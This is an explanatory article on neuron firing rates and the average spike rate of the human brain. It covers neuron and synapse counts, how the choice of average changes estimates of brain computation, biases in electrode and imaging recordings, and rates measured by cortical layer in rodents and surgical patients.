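# Firing rates across neuron types and the average spike rate of the human brain

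## What is a firing rate, and which average describes a whole brain?

A neuron is a cell that receives, combines and passes on electrical signals. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons, which signal to one another mainly with spikes, or action potentials, which are electrical pulses about a millisecond long. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, in hertz (Hz), averaged over a stated period. Rates differ more than a hundredfold between types of neuron. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, fire tens of times a second, while many pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cerebral cortex, fire less than once a second.

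Many estimates of the brain's computing power multiply the average firing rate over all these cells by the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, so a tenfold error in the rate changes the estimate tenfold. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) per second would be enough to match the brain's performance.

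### Spikes, rates and the recovery time

Signals from other cells arrive mostly on a neuron's dendrites, its branched input fibres, and add up in the cell body. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron produces a spike at or near the start of its axon, the output fibre. *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas, 2012) gives the voltage inside the cell, relative to the outside, as about −65 millivolts at rest and about +35 millivolts at the peak of a spike. Sodium ions flowing in raise the voltage, and potassium ions then flow out and bring it back down.

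The spike travels along the axon to the synapses, where it may release a chemical transmitter onto the next cell. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, whether or not any transmitter comes out. Axons branch, so a single spike causes a synaptic event at every synapse the axon makes, often thousands of them.

A firing rate is the number of spikes a neuron fires divided by the time over which they are counted. The choice of period can change the rate greatly. A neuron that fires 20 spikes in one second and then rests for 99 seconds has a rate of 20 Hz over the first second and 0.2 Hz over the whole 100. Both figures are correct, but only the second is suitable for estimating how many spikes a brain produces in an hour or a day.

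A firing rate can also be an average over many neurons at one moment. *What's different with spiking neurons?*, a chapter on neural modelling, notes that this population average can respond rapidly to changes in input, which a rate averaged over time cannot. A whole-brain average covers every neuron over a long period, so it hides both bursts and differences between cells.

A neuron's maximum firing rate depends on how quickly it recovers after each spike. The channels that let sodium into the cell shut after a spike and cannot reopen immediately. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives typical recovery times in *Neuron firing rates in humans*. For the first 1–2 milliseconds, even a strong stimulus cannot set off another spike. Full recovery takes about 3–4 milliseconds, and until then a second spike needs a stronger stimulus than usual. One spike per millisecond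 would be 1,000 Hz, and one every 4 milliseconds would be 250 Hz, so the maximum lies somewhere between a few hundred hertz and 1,000 Hz. These recovery times are general figures, not measurements of each type of neuron.

Usual rates are far lower. AI Impacts guesses that the average human neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times a second. Even at 2 spikes a second, with 4 milliseconds of recovery after each, a neuron spends less than 1% of its time recovering. Recovery time therefore limits the fastest bursts of the fastest cells but has almost no effect on the average. Martins and colleagues give 5 to 100 spikes a second for a "typical" human neuron. The two ranges do not overlap, which shows how loosely writers have used "typical" and "average" for firing rates.

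### How many neurons and synapses there are

The usual source for the number of neurons is *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009). Counting the brain's cells under a microscope is hard because the brain is large and its cell density varies widely, so the team first ground preserved brains in detergent to make a suspension of loose cell nuclei. They stirred it to make it uniform, counted the nuclei in small samples and scaled up to the full volume. To find what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons, they used an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons. The brains came from four men aged 50 to 71 who had died of causes unrelated to the nervous system.

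| Region | Neurons (billions) | Share of neurons | Share of brain mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69.03 | 80% | 10% |
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 16.34 | 19% | 82% |
| Rest of the brain | 0.69 | 0.8% | 8% |
| Whole brain | 86.06 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, tiny excitatory neurons that are the most numerous type in the human brain. The "rest of the brain" covers the basal ganglia, the diencephalon (which includes the thalamus) and most of the brainstem. Its count is slightly too low because Azevedo and colleagues left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, and because NeuN staining misses some kinds of neuron, including Purkinje cells. The team judged the missing cells too few to matter to the totals. That is reasonable for a count of cells but less obviously safe for a count of spikes, because a small population of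 fast-firing neurons can add substantially to the total.

The 2009 count of 86 billion neurons came from the brains of four men, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that the 95% margin of error on the mean is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the average for men could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second study used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found only 62 to 72 billion neurons per brain. Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. Roberto Lent, a senior author on the 2009 count whose group also did the second study, defended the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) but advised using it with caution. Older methods gave higher numbers. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, notes that earlier counts of 21–26 billion for the cortex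 and 101 billion for the cerebellum would add up to more than 120 billion.

This dispute matters little for the average firing rate. Dividing a brain's total spikes per second by 67 billion neurons, the mean for the five women, instead of 86 billion would raise the average by 28%, which is small compared with the twentyfold range that AI Impacts gives for the rate itself. Published counts also agree more closely on the ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons than on the total. Azevedo and colleagues found 4.2 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) lists published counts that include 54 billion neurons for the cerebellum and 12.7 billion for the cortex, a ratio of 4.3. The older, higher counts give ratios between 3.9 and 4.8.

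Synapses are harder to count. Tang and colleagues (2001), in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, estimated the number in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex. They used an electron microscope to measure the density of synapses in small blocks of tissue, then multiplied it by the neocortex's volume. The average across five young men's brains was 164 trillion (about 1.6 × 10^14), with a standard deviation of 17% of the mean. About two thirds of the variance came from imprecise sampling, and the rest from real differences between the men. Pakkenberg and colleagues (2003), in *Aging and the human neocortex*, give a similar total of 150 trillion. Dividing either total by 16 billion cortical neurons gives roughly 10,000 synapses per neuron.

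The true uncertainty is probably wider than 17%, because estimates of synapse density differ by much more. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped 1.05 cubic millimetres of temporal cortex removed from a woman with epilepsy. Software detected about 150 million synapses, but manual checks showed that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and had marked some that did not exist. Correcting for these errors and for misclassified synapses gave a total of 153 million, or about 146 million per cubic millimetre. The computer model in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex, four and a half times as many. Neither one patient's tissue nor a single constant can represent the whole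 cortex, but a total calculated as density times volume will differ by the same factor depending on which density is used.

No comparable synapse count covers the whole brain, so AI Impacts extrapolates from the cortex. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume, so if the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the cortex. The neocortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, so if the number of synapses is proportional to energy use, the whole brain has about 2.3 times as many. With 140 trillion synapses in the cortex, the whole brain would have 180 to 320 trillion.

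### Mean, median and synapse-weighted average

In a toy brain of ten neurons, one fires at 50 Hz and the other nine at 0.1 Hz each. Together they produce 50.9 spikes per second, so the mean rate is 5.09 Hz, although no neuron fires at close to that rate. The median, the middle rate when all ten are ranked, is 0.1 Hz, which is a better guide to what an experimenter would see on picking a neuron at random. The mean is the right average for calculating the total, because multiplying the median by ten would give only 1 spike per second. Real firing rates, in the cortex for example, are skewed in the same direction, so their mean is also higher than their median.

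The mean over all neurons is the per-neuron average: all the spikes per second in the brain, divided by the number of neurons. For the human brain, the regional counts fix how much each part contributes:

per-neuron average = 0.80 × (cerebellar mean) + 0.19 × (cortical mean) + 0.008 × (mean of the rest)

If every cerebellar neuron fired 0.1 Hz faster, the brain's average rate would rise by 0.08 Hz, the same increase as if every neuron outside the cortex and cerebellum fired 10 Hz faster. The per-neuron average of the human brain therefore depends largely on how fast cerebellar granule cells fire, whatever the firing rate in the cortex.

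That makes it a poor number to multiply by synapses. What such a calculation needs is the number of synaptic events per second, and a neuron's contribution to that is its firing rate times the number of synapses its axon makes. If neuron *i* fires at rate *r*ᵢ and makes *s*ᵢ synapses, then

synapse-weighted average = (*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + …) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

This average weights each neuron by its number of synapses. Multiplying it by the total number of synapses gives exactly the number of synaptic events per second.

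If each slow neuron in the toy brain makes 1,000 synapses, the per-neuron average stays at 5.09 Hz however many synapses the fast neuron makes, because the firing rates don't change.

| Synapses made by the fast neuron | Synapses in all | Synapse-weighted average | Actual synaptic events per second | Synapses × per-neuron average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,010 | 0.16 Hz | 1,400 | 45,861 |
| 100 | 9,100 | 0.65 Hz | 5,900 | 46,319 |
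| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5.09 Hz | 50,900 | 50,900 |
| 10,000 | 19,000 | 26.4 Hz | 500,900 | 96,710 |

When all ten neurons make the same number of synapses, the two averages agree. If the fast neuron makes only 100 synapses, the per-neuron average overstates the number of synaptic events almost eightfold, and if it makes 10,000, the per-neuron average understates the number about fivefold. The difference between the two averages equals the covariance of firing rate and synapse number across neurons, divided by the mean number of synapses per neuron. It is zero when fast and slow neurons make the same number of synapses on average. Estimates that multiply a per-neuron rate by a synapse count depend on this assumption, which is usually unstated.

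Published figures for "synapses per neuron" do not settle the matter. They range from 1,000 to 30,000 in the cases Nowinski considers, and they may not distinguish the synapses a neuron makes from those it receives. The two numbers have the same average over a closed network, because every synapse connects one neuron to another, but they can differ greatly for a single cell type. AI Impacts writes that granule cells have only a handful of synapses, which is true of the synapses they receive. Their axons make many more, and the weighting uses the number they make.

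AI Impacts' extrapolation gives a rough idea of the weights in the human brain. It puts between 43% and 77% of the brain's synapses in the neocortex, although the cerebral cortex has only 19% of the neurons. Some synapses in the cortex belong to axons from elsewhere, mainly the thalamus, so these percentages somewhat overstate the weight of cortical neurons. Even so, cortical neurons count for much more in the synapse-weighted average than in the per-neuron average, so the firing rates of pyramidal cells matter more to estimates of synaptic events.

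## How are firing rates measured, and how many quiet neurons do recordings miss?

Pyramidal cells and cerebellar granule cells strongly affect the brain's average firing rate, but they are hard to measure because many of them seldom fire. Most published firing rates come from electrodes that detect a neuron only when it fires. These recordings miss any neuron that stays quiet throughout the experiment, so the average over the remaining neurons is too high. The size of the error depends on the recording method, the state of the animal and the rules for choosing which cells to keep.

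### Extracellular electrodes and spike sorting

An extracellular electrode is a fine wire or silicon probe that sits in the fluid between cells. When a nearby neuron fires, the current through its membrane briefly changes the voltage at the electrode, typically by less than a thousandth of a volt. The signal fades quickly with distance. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* (Pedreira, Martinez et al., 2012) divides the tissue around the tip into three zones. Within about 50 micrometres, spikes are large enough to attribute to individual neurons. Between 50 and 140 micrometres, they stand out from the noise but are too small to show which neuron fired. Beyond that, they only add to the noise.

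An electrode usually picks up several neurons at once, so software has to work out which spikes came from which cell, a step known as spike sorting. A typical program marks each moment when the voltage crosses a threshold, cuts out the waveform around it and groups waveforms of similar size and shape. Each group, or "unit", should correspond to one neuron. Researchers can check this because a neuron needs time to recover after a spike, so two spikes less than about a millisecond apart must have come from different cells. However, Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* that a unit can pass this test and still contain a neighbour's spikes.

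Sorting errors tend to raise the apparent firing rate. The software needs enough spikes to identify a neuron's waveform, so it may fail to separate out a neuron that rarely fires, and may assign its few spikes to a more active neighbour. Pedreira and colleagues measured the losses in 95 simulated ten-minute recordings, each with 2 to 20 neurons firing at 0.1 to 2 Hz. Three experts sorted the recordings without knowing the answers. They identified the neurons almost perfectly when there were few, but the number they identified correctly levelled off at 8 to 10, even with 20 present. In the recordings with the most neurons, they missed about 80% of those that fired below 0.5 Hz, compared with about 50% of the faster ones. Most errors came from grouping two or more neurons as one, and a different sorting program gave very similar results.

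Tests on simulated data have since helped improve the software considerably. But according to *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*, the usual simulations leave out differences between neurons that affect how well a program can sort their spikes.

### Patch and cell-attached recording

A glass pipette with a fine tip can record from a single neuron. In cell-attached recording, the experimenter presses the tip against the cell's membrane and detects spikes that almost certainly come from that cell. Juxtacellular recording is a version with looser contact. In whole-cell recording, suction breaks the membrane under the tip, so the pipette measures the voltage inside the cell, including changes caused by inputs too weak to trigger a spike.

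In juxtacellular recording, the experimenter can find a cell even if it is silent, because the electrical resistance at the electrode's tip rises when it meets a membrane. The sample therefore includes silent neurons as well as active ones. For this reason, *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* used the method in freely moving rats. Dentate granule cells are in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and are a different cell type from the granule cells of the cerebellum. The vast majority were silent while the rats explored.

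Silent neurons can still receive input from other neurons. *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* (Barth and Poulet, 2012) reviews how activity is distributed across neurons in primary sensory cortex, where a minority of neurons produces most of the spikes. Neurons in the upper layers receive plenty of input, but they fire much less often than neurons in the middle and deep layers, and some do not fire at all. Barth and Poulet say these findings came from recording and imaging methods that do not select cells for being active.

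A pipette records only one cell at a time, often for only a few minutes. In this literature, a "silent" neuron is usually one that fired no spikes during the recording. If a neuron fires at random at an average rate *r*, the chance of recording no spikes in *T* seconds is e^(−*rT*). In five minutes, a neuron with a rate of 0.01 Hz has a 5% chance of firing no spikes, and one with a rate of 0.001 Hz has a 74% chance. A five-minute recording with no spikes therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.01 Hz.

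Pipettes can also test other electrodes. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* describes using a pipette to record the true spike times of one cortical neuron while a silicon probe recorded from the same spot. In one such paired recording, the detection software appeared to find every spike. In another, it detected events at only 35 of the neuron's 150 spike times, and some of those events probably came from other cells. Even before sorting begins, detection software can therefore miss most of the spikes from an active neuron close to the probe.

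### Calcium imaging

When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. Researchers can give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film many cells at once through a microscope. Cells that contain the protein are visible whether or not they fire, so imaging can count quiet neurons that an electrode would miss.

Calcium imaging is better for comparing active and quiet cells than for measuring their firing rates in hertz. Most studies record only 1 to 30 frames a second, and the glow far outlasts each spike. Brightness is also not proportional to the number of spikes, so a burst of four can produce a signal many times larger than four isolated spikes. Siegle and colleagues checked their analysis against recordings that combined imaging with a pipette on the same cell. Their standard method detected nothing in about 75% of the 100-millisecond intervals that contained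 spikes. It also reported false events in 8% of intervals, and an alternative method did so in 21%. At ten intervals a second, 8% is nearly one false event per second, which is higher than the true firing rate of many pyramidal cells.

Imaging and electrodes also tend to sample different layers of the cortex. Light scatters in tissue, which limits most imaging to the top millimetre. *Large-Scale Neural Recording Technologies for Investigating Circuit Dysfunction and Functional Biomarker Discovery* describes an imaging bias towards layers 2 and 3, which are among the quiet upper layers in Barth and Poulet's review. The electrode recordings that Siegle and colleagues analysed were instead biased towards layer 5, which contains large, highly active cells.

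### Anaesthesia, searching and cut-offs

Anaesthesia changes which neurons fire as well as how fast they fire. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* notes that some neurons in the cortex and hippocampus are silent in awake animals but detectable under anaesthesia. On one theory, the cortex actively keeps its firing sparse, meaning that few neurons are strongly active at any one time. Berkes, White and Fiser tested this theory in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, partly by comparing awake rats with rats under different depths of anaesthesia, and their results went against it. Firing rates measured under anaesthesia can't be converted into waking rates with a single factor.

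Experimenters can also introduce bias when they look for cells. Traditionally, they advance a single metal electrode slowly, often while showing the animal test stimuli, and stop when a neuron fires clearly. This favours large, active neurons that respond to the stimuli. Neuropixels probes, silicon shafts with hundreds of closely spaced recording sites, reduce the need to search because they record whatever fires along the shaft. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that these probes found a lower percentage of face-selective cells in monkeys than earlier work with single tungsten electrodes, probably because the probes pick up many nearby neurons, including smaller ones. According to *Neuropixels reveal laminar microcircuit organization in monkey V1 in vivo*, older recordings may also underrepresent small cells in the middle layers of monkey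 visual cortex.

Some quiet neurons are lost during analysis because researchers often discard units with few spikes. With so few spikes, they cannot reliably judge whether a unit is a single neuron or how it responds to stimuli. A test of the sorting program *RT-Sort* excluded recording channels with fewer than 0.1 spikes per second. That cut-off is reasonable for testing software, but in a survey of firing rates it would remove every neuron that fires once in 20 seconds, even if the electrode had detected each spike. Large probe surveys, such as the International Brain Laboratory's survey of the mouse brain, also depend on sorting and quality filters, so their averages describe only the units that passed.

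### The argument for silent neurons

The main argument for a large silent population is that electrodes detect far fewer neurons than lie within their range. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* estimates that about a hundred neurons lie within 50 micrometres of an electrode, yet a single channel generally yields fewer than ten. *Local Circuit Analysis with Integrated LargeScale Recording of Neuronal Activity and Optogenetics* uses a range of 140 micrometres for a tetrode, a bundle of four wires, in the hippocampus. About 1,000 neurons lie within that range, but software can reliably separate only 5 to 15. If all the missing neurons were healthy but silent, at least 90% of the cells in such tissue would be silent. Some neuroscientists call silent neurons "dark neurons", after the dark matter of astronomy.

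Saak Ovsepian went further and argued that most neurons in the intact brain are "permanently silent". The science blogger Neuroskeptic was unconvinced in *Silent Neurons* (2019). A recording that lasts minutes or hours cannot show that a neuron is permanently silent.

The 90% figure assumes that silence alone explains the gap, but there are several other causes. Inserting an electrode damages nearby cells, and the body of the probe can block signals from cells behind it. Spike sorting may matter more. If experts can correctly separate only 8 to 10 neurons on one channel, as in Pedreira and colleagues' simulations, a single electrode would yield at most about ten units even if all hundred neurons around it were firing, so a low yield is weak evidence of silence. The argument also applies mainly to pyramidal cells and granule cells, because Purkinje cells and the inhibitory cells of the cortex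 are rarely silent.

The assumed range of the electrode makes an even larger difference. In the 20 paired recordings in *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, no neuron more than 48 micrometres from the probe produced a large spike on it. At 40,000 to 60,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, the half-sphere of tissue within 50 micrometres of a recording site holds only 10 to 15 neurons, about as many as dense silicon probes detect. The paper concludes that there may be no dark neuron problem, although more data are needed from other regions and cell types. A range of 140 micrometres would make the half-sphere 22 times as large, with 230 to 345 neurons in it. The number also depends on cell density. Pedreira and colleagues use 300,000 neurons per cubic millimetre for the rat hippocampus, at least five times the cortical figure, so a calculation for the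 hippocampus does not apply to the cortex.

Electrodes can detect nearly every cell in good conditions. In *Recording spikes from a large fraction of the ganglion cells*, Segev, Goodhouse and colleagues (2004) used a dense array to record from all or nearly all of the ganglion cells (the retina's output neurons) in a patch of retina. The retina is thin and can lie flat against the array, while a probe in the cortex has to pass through a thick block of cells.

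### Estimates from dense probes

In the cortex, Siegle and colleagues recorded an average of 116 units per Neuropixels probe with the broad spikes typical of excitatory neurons, before any quality filtering. If a probe detects neurons up to 50 micrometres away, this implies 42,000 such neurons per cubic millimetre. Anatomical counts give about 90,000 excitatory neurons per cubic millimetre in mouse visual cortex, so the probes detected a little under half of the expected cells.

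The calculation is sensitive to the range because the volume grows with the square of the range. A range of 35 micrometres would raise the implied density to 86,000, leaving almost no missing neurons, while 70 micrometres would lower it to 21,000, less than a quarter of the anatomical count. Some units contain spikes from more than one neuron, so the 116 units may represent more than 116 cells.

Siegle and colleagues also compared 11,030 neurons from electrode recordings with 41,578 from imaging, and found that a larger share responded to visual stimuli in the electrode data. To make the two sets match, they had to remove the least active 61% to 93% of the imaged neurons, depending on the visual area. Keeping only the electrode units with no detectable contamination also brought the two sets closer. Units that mix spikes from several neurons therefore explain part of the difference, so the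 61% to 93% is not the share of cells that electrodes miss.

Many of the neurons that older probes miss are active. Ye, Shelton and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-high-density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings*, built a probe with recording sites 6 micrometres apart, then resampled its data to imitate the wider spacing of the original Neuropixels. The denser layout found more than twice as many neurons that responded reliably to images. Among those that passed strict quality tests, it found 1.7 times as many, so the older layout would have missed about 40% of them because of the spacing and size of its recording sites.

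The new probe recorded an average of 147 units per recording along 288 micrometres of mouse visual cortex. By Siegle and colleagues' method, about 100 excitatory neurons should lie within 50 micrometres of that length of probe. The count may be higher because it includes inhibitory cells and perhaps some neurons farther away. About 10% of the units in this area also had the very small electrical footprint typical of axons, whose cell bodies may be elsewhere. The count therefore doesn't prove that the probe missed no neurons, but it is hard to reconcile with 90% of neurons in this tissue being silent, unless the probe's range is much greater than 50 micrometres.

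Even the densest probe cannot detect a neuron that never fires. To measure the fraction of silent neurons directly, experimenters would need to select many neurons with a pipette, regardless of their activity, and count how many a nearby probe also detects. The 20 published pairs of pipette and probe recordings are too few to measure this fraction for even one cell type.

### How missing neurons change the average

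Suppose 10 out of 100 neurons fire at 5 Hz and 90 fire at 0.05 Hz. Together they produce 50 + 4.5 = 54.5 spikes per second, so the true mean is about 0.55 Hz. A recording that detects only the 10 active neurons gives a mean of 5 Hz, about nine times the true mean. The error shrinks quickly as the recording detects more of the quiet neurons.

| Share of quiet neurons detected (all active neurons detected) | Mean rate in the recording |
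|---|---|
| 0% | 5 Hz |
| 10% | 2.7 Hz |
| 25% | 1.6 Hz |
| 50% | 0.95 Hz |
| 100% | 0.55 Hz |

The estimate of the true mean depends much more on how many quiet neurons are missed than on their exact firing rate. Quiet neurons produce only 8% of the spikes, and if they never fired, the true mean would be 0.5 Hz.

Missing neurons do not always bias the mean. A recording that detects half of the active cells and half of the quiet ones still gives 0.55 Hz. If it detects 50% of the active cells but only 20% of the quiet ones, roughly the detection rates in Pedreira and colleagues' fullest simulations, it gives 1.1 Hz, about twice the true mean. Merging neurons into shared units would raise the figure further, because the same spikes would be divided among fewer units.

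A more reliable method is to divide the total number of recorded spikes by the number of neurons that anatomy predicts within range, instead of by the number of recorded units. For Siegle and colleagues' recordings, this means dividing by 90,000 neurons instead of 42,000 units, which would lower the mean rate by a factor of about 2.1. This correction is too large if any of the missing neurons fire. AI Impacts applies a tenfold correction to recorded rates, which would suit tissue where nine in ten neurons are missing from the data and nearly silent. The recordings from mouse visual cortex do not support so large a correction if the detection range is 50 micrometres.

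## How often do cortical pyramidal cells fire?

Many, probably most, pyramidal cells in the cortex of an awake animal fire less than once a second. A minority fire at 10 Hz or more, and they produce so many of the spikes that the mean rate is several times the median. The mean also varies between cortical layers, from about 0.5 Hz to several hertz in awake rats.

The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface inwards. Layer 1 contains few cell bodies. Layers 2 and 3, which researchers usually treat together, send their axons mainly to other parts of the cortex. Layer 4 receives much of the sensory input relayed by the thalamus. Layer 5 provides most of the output to the rest of the brain, and many layer 6 cells send axons back to the thalamus.

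### Rates by layer in awake rodents

Some of the most useful data come from barrel cortex, the area of a rodent's cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Two teams made cell-attached recordings there, which detect quiet neurons as well as active ones. O'Connor, Peron and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Activity in Barrel Cortex Underlying Vibrissa-Based Object Localization in Mice*, recorded from every neuron the pipette met, 106 in all, in mice trained to feel for a small pole with their whiskers and lick for water if it was in the right place. De Kock, Pie and colleagues (2021), in *High-frequency burst spiking in layer 5 thick-tufted pyramids of rat primary somatosensory*, recorded from untrained rats that whisked (swept their whiskers back and forth) and touched an object freely. They sorted 67 excitatory neurons into types by shape, depth and activity.

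| Layer | Mice in the task: mean (Hz) | Median (Hz) | Cells | Rats at rest: mean (Hz) | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3.04 | 0.18 | 41 | 0.53 | 11 |
| 4 | 11.96 | 3.48 | 27 | 0.72 | 16 |
| 5, slender-tufted | – | – | – | 1.80 | 13 |
| 5, thick-tufted | – | – | – | 7.68 | 17 |
| 5, all cells | 11.87 | 9.13 | 24 | – | – |
| 6 | 2.30 | 0.48 | 14 | 0.90 | 10 |
| All layers | 7.35 | 1.54 | 106 | – | – |

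Firing rates are much higher in layer 5 than in layers 2/3 and 6 in both species. In the rats, the difference comes mainly from thick-tufted cells, large pyramidal cells that send axons to the thalamus, midbrain and brainstem. They fired about 14 times as fast as the cells in layers 2/3. Slender-tufted cells, which project to the striatum and to the cortex on the other side of the brain, fired at less than a quarter of the thick-tufted rate.

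In the mice, half of the layer 2/3 cells fired less than once every five seconds, but the mean rate was 17 times the median. Eleven of these 41 cells were silent neurons, with spontaneous rates below 0.0083 Hz, or one spike in two minutes. Across all layers, 44% of neurons fired below 1 Hz and 11% fired above 20 Hz. The most active 10% of neurons produced about half of all the spikes, and the least active 50% produced less than 3%.

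Firing rates vary so much that a mean from a few dozen cells is imprecise. The standard deviation in layers 2/3 of the mice was 7.36 Hz, which gives the mean of 3.04 Hz a standard error of about 1.1 Hz. A single neuron firing at 41 Hz would raise the mean of 41 cells by 1 Hz.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why layer 4 fired 17 times as fast in the mice as in the rats. Cell type may matter more than behaviour, which O'Connor and colleagues thought explained why their rates differed from those of other studies. The average rate across their neurons did not change significantly when the mice stopped doing the task, and the rats' layer 4 cells reached only 2.45 Hz when the whiskers touched something. O'Connor and colleagues could not routinely label the neurons they recorded, so their sample probably includes fast-spiking interneurons, the inhibitory cells that can fire at hundreds of hertz.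 A pipette is also more likely to meet a large cell than a small one. Their means therefore cover cortical neurons of all types and are probably too high for pyramidal cells alone.

A mean for the whole cortex also depends on how many cells of each type the cortex contains. The plain average of the 67 rat neurons, a quarter of which were thick-tufted cells, is 2.7 Hz. De Kock and colleagues instead multiplied the rate of each type by its number in a barrel column, the block of cortex that serves one whisker. They estimated that the column's 14,800 excitatory neurons produce 2,300 spikes every 100 milliseconds at rest, or about 1.55 Hz per neuron. Layer 4 has 5,800 of these neurons (39%) but contributes only about 18% of the spikes, because its neurons average 0.72 Hz. The same weighting barely changes the result for the mice. The layer means from O'Connor and colleagues, weighted by the published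 cell counts they used, give an average of 7.1 Hz.

Other areas and methods show a similar pattern. In mouse visual cortex, *Layer-Specific Physiological Features and Interlaminar Interactions in the Primary Visual Cortex* found that principal cells fired fastest in layer 5 and slowest near the surface, with strongly skewed rates in every layer. *Neural coding in barrel cortex during whisker-guided locomotion* reports that rates in running mice were higher in deeper layers. In awake macaques, *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that any one natural image drove only about 0.5% of upper-layer cells in visual cortex to more than half of their maximum response.

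Average rates don't show short bursts of faster firing. De Kock and colleagues found these bursts in every type of excitatory cell they studied and in 78% of the recordings at rest. A burst typically had two to five spikes, no more than 10 milliseconds apart.

### Touch, movement and sleep

Touch raised the firing rates of most cell types in de Kock and colleagues' rats. When the whisker that a column serves touched an object, cells in layers 2/3 averaged 1.90 Hz over the next 100 milliseconds, and thick-tufted cells averaged 11.32 Hz. The whole column produced 4,300 spikes in that time, or 2.9 Hz per excitatory neuron, 1.9 times the resting rate. When a neighbouring whisker touched an object, the average rose only to 2.1 Hz.

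Whisking without touch had little effect on most cell types. The mean rate for layer 6 fell from 0.90 to 0.24 Hz, but the comparison used ten cells or fewer. *Somatosensory control of thalamic relay neurons is regulated by two distinct layer*, a later study of awake mice, found that layer 6 was instead more active during whisking. The two studies differ in species and recording method, and neither establishes how layer 6 responds to movement in general.

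Sleep usually lowers cortical firing rates, by an amount that depends on the stage. *Local field potentials and single unit dynamics in motor cortex* reports that both broad-spike and fast-spiking neurons in macaque motor cortex fired less in deeper sleep. Neurons in the deep layers of mouse visual cortex were also less active in non-REM sleep than in waking. *Neuronal firing rates diverge during REM and homogenize during non-REM* divided neurons in the frontal cortex of rats into five groups by firing rate. The group averages rose by 25% to 54% from non-REM to REM sleep, with larger increases among the faster cells. The spread of rates widened in REM sleep and narrowed again in non-REM sleep.

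In the hippocampus, rates did not rise in the same way on entering REM sleep. The review *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* cites a human study in which hippocampal neurons averaged 2 Hz in waking and 1.2 Hz in REM sleep. Those averages may include inhibitory cells, so the pyramidal cells probably fired more slowly. Many hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in a particular location. A place cell may fire rapidly in one corner of a room and hardly at all elsewhere, so its average rate depends on how long the animal spends in that corner.

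Anaesthesia can have a larger effect than sleep. According to the same review, the anaesthetic propofol reduced the mean rate in human cortex by more than 80%, while a 2016 study found no significant difference between waking and sleep. Apart from anaesthesia, most of these changes are less than three- or fourfold. Firing rates within one layer often differ more than a hundredfold between neurons, so a sample's mix of cells usually matters more than whether the animal was resting or active.

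### Recordings from surgical patients

Researchers can record single neurons in people when surgeons have a medical reason to open the skull or implant electrodes. The same review reports that mean rates in human cortex are typically 0.1 to 1.4 Hz, although some studies found 4 to 7 Hz. It attributes the disagreement mostly to the methods used to detect and sort spikes.

The lowest rates come from studies that separated pyramidal cells from interneurons. According to the review, Peyrache and colleagues recorded from layers 2 and 3 of the temporal cortex during sleep with a Utah-type array, a grid of short needles. They classified cells by spike shape and found mean rates of about 0.3 Hz for pyramidal cells and 2 Hz for interneurons. If a fifth of the neurons in a sample are interneurons, these rates give a mean of 0.64 Hz for the whole sample, about twice the pyramidal mean.

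*Travelling spindles create necessary conditions for spike-timing-dependent plasticity in humans* provides a rough check on Peyrache and colleagues' 0.3 Hz. It covers 156 probable pyramidal cells and 39 interneurons in four people with epilepsy, recorded mainly in the upper layers during non-REM sleep. Sleep spindles, brief waves of activity at about 12 Hz, lasted 0.47 seconds on average. Pyramidal cells fired at least once on the same electrode contact as the spindle in 7.9% of spindles, and interneurons in 36%. If the spikes came at random times and each contact picked up one cell of each type, these percentages would correspond to about 0.2 Hz for pyramidal cells and 1 Hz for interneurons. Bursts would make the true rates higher. The pyramidal rate is of the same order as Peyrache and colleagues' figure, though it applies only to spindles.

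Utah arrays sample one depth, while a Neuropixels probe can record through the full thickness of the cortex. Paulk, Kfir and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings with single-cell resolution in human cortex using high-density Neuropixels*, isolated 202, 178 and 19 single units in three patients, one awake and two under general anaesthesia. Units with narrow spikes, which often come from inhibitory cells, fired at only slightly different rates from units with wide spikes. Peyrache and colleagues found a sevenfold gap, and the results may differ because of the anaesthesia or because spike width is an imperfect guide to cell type.

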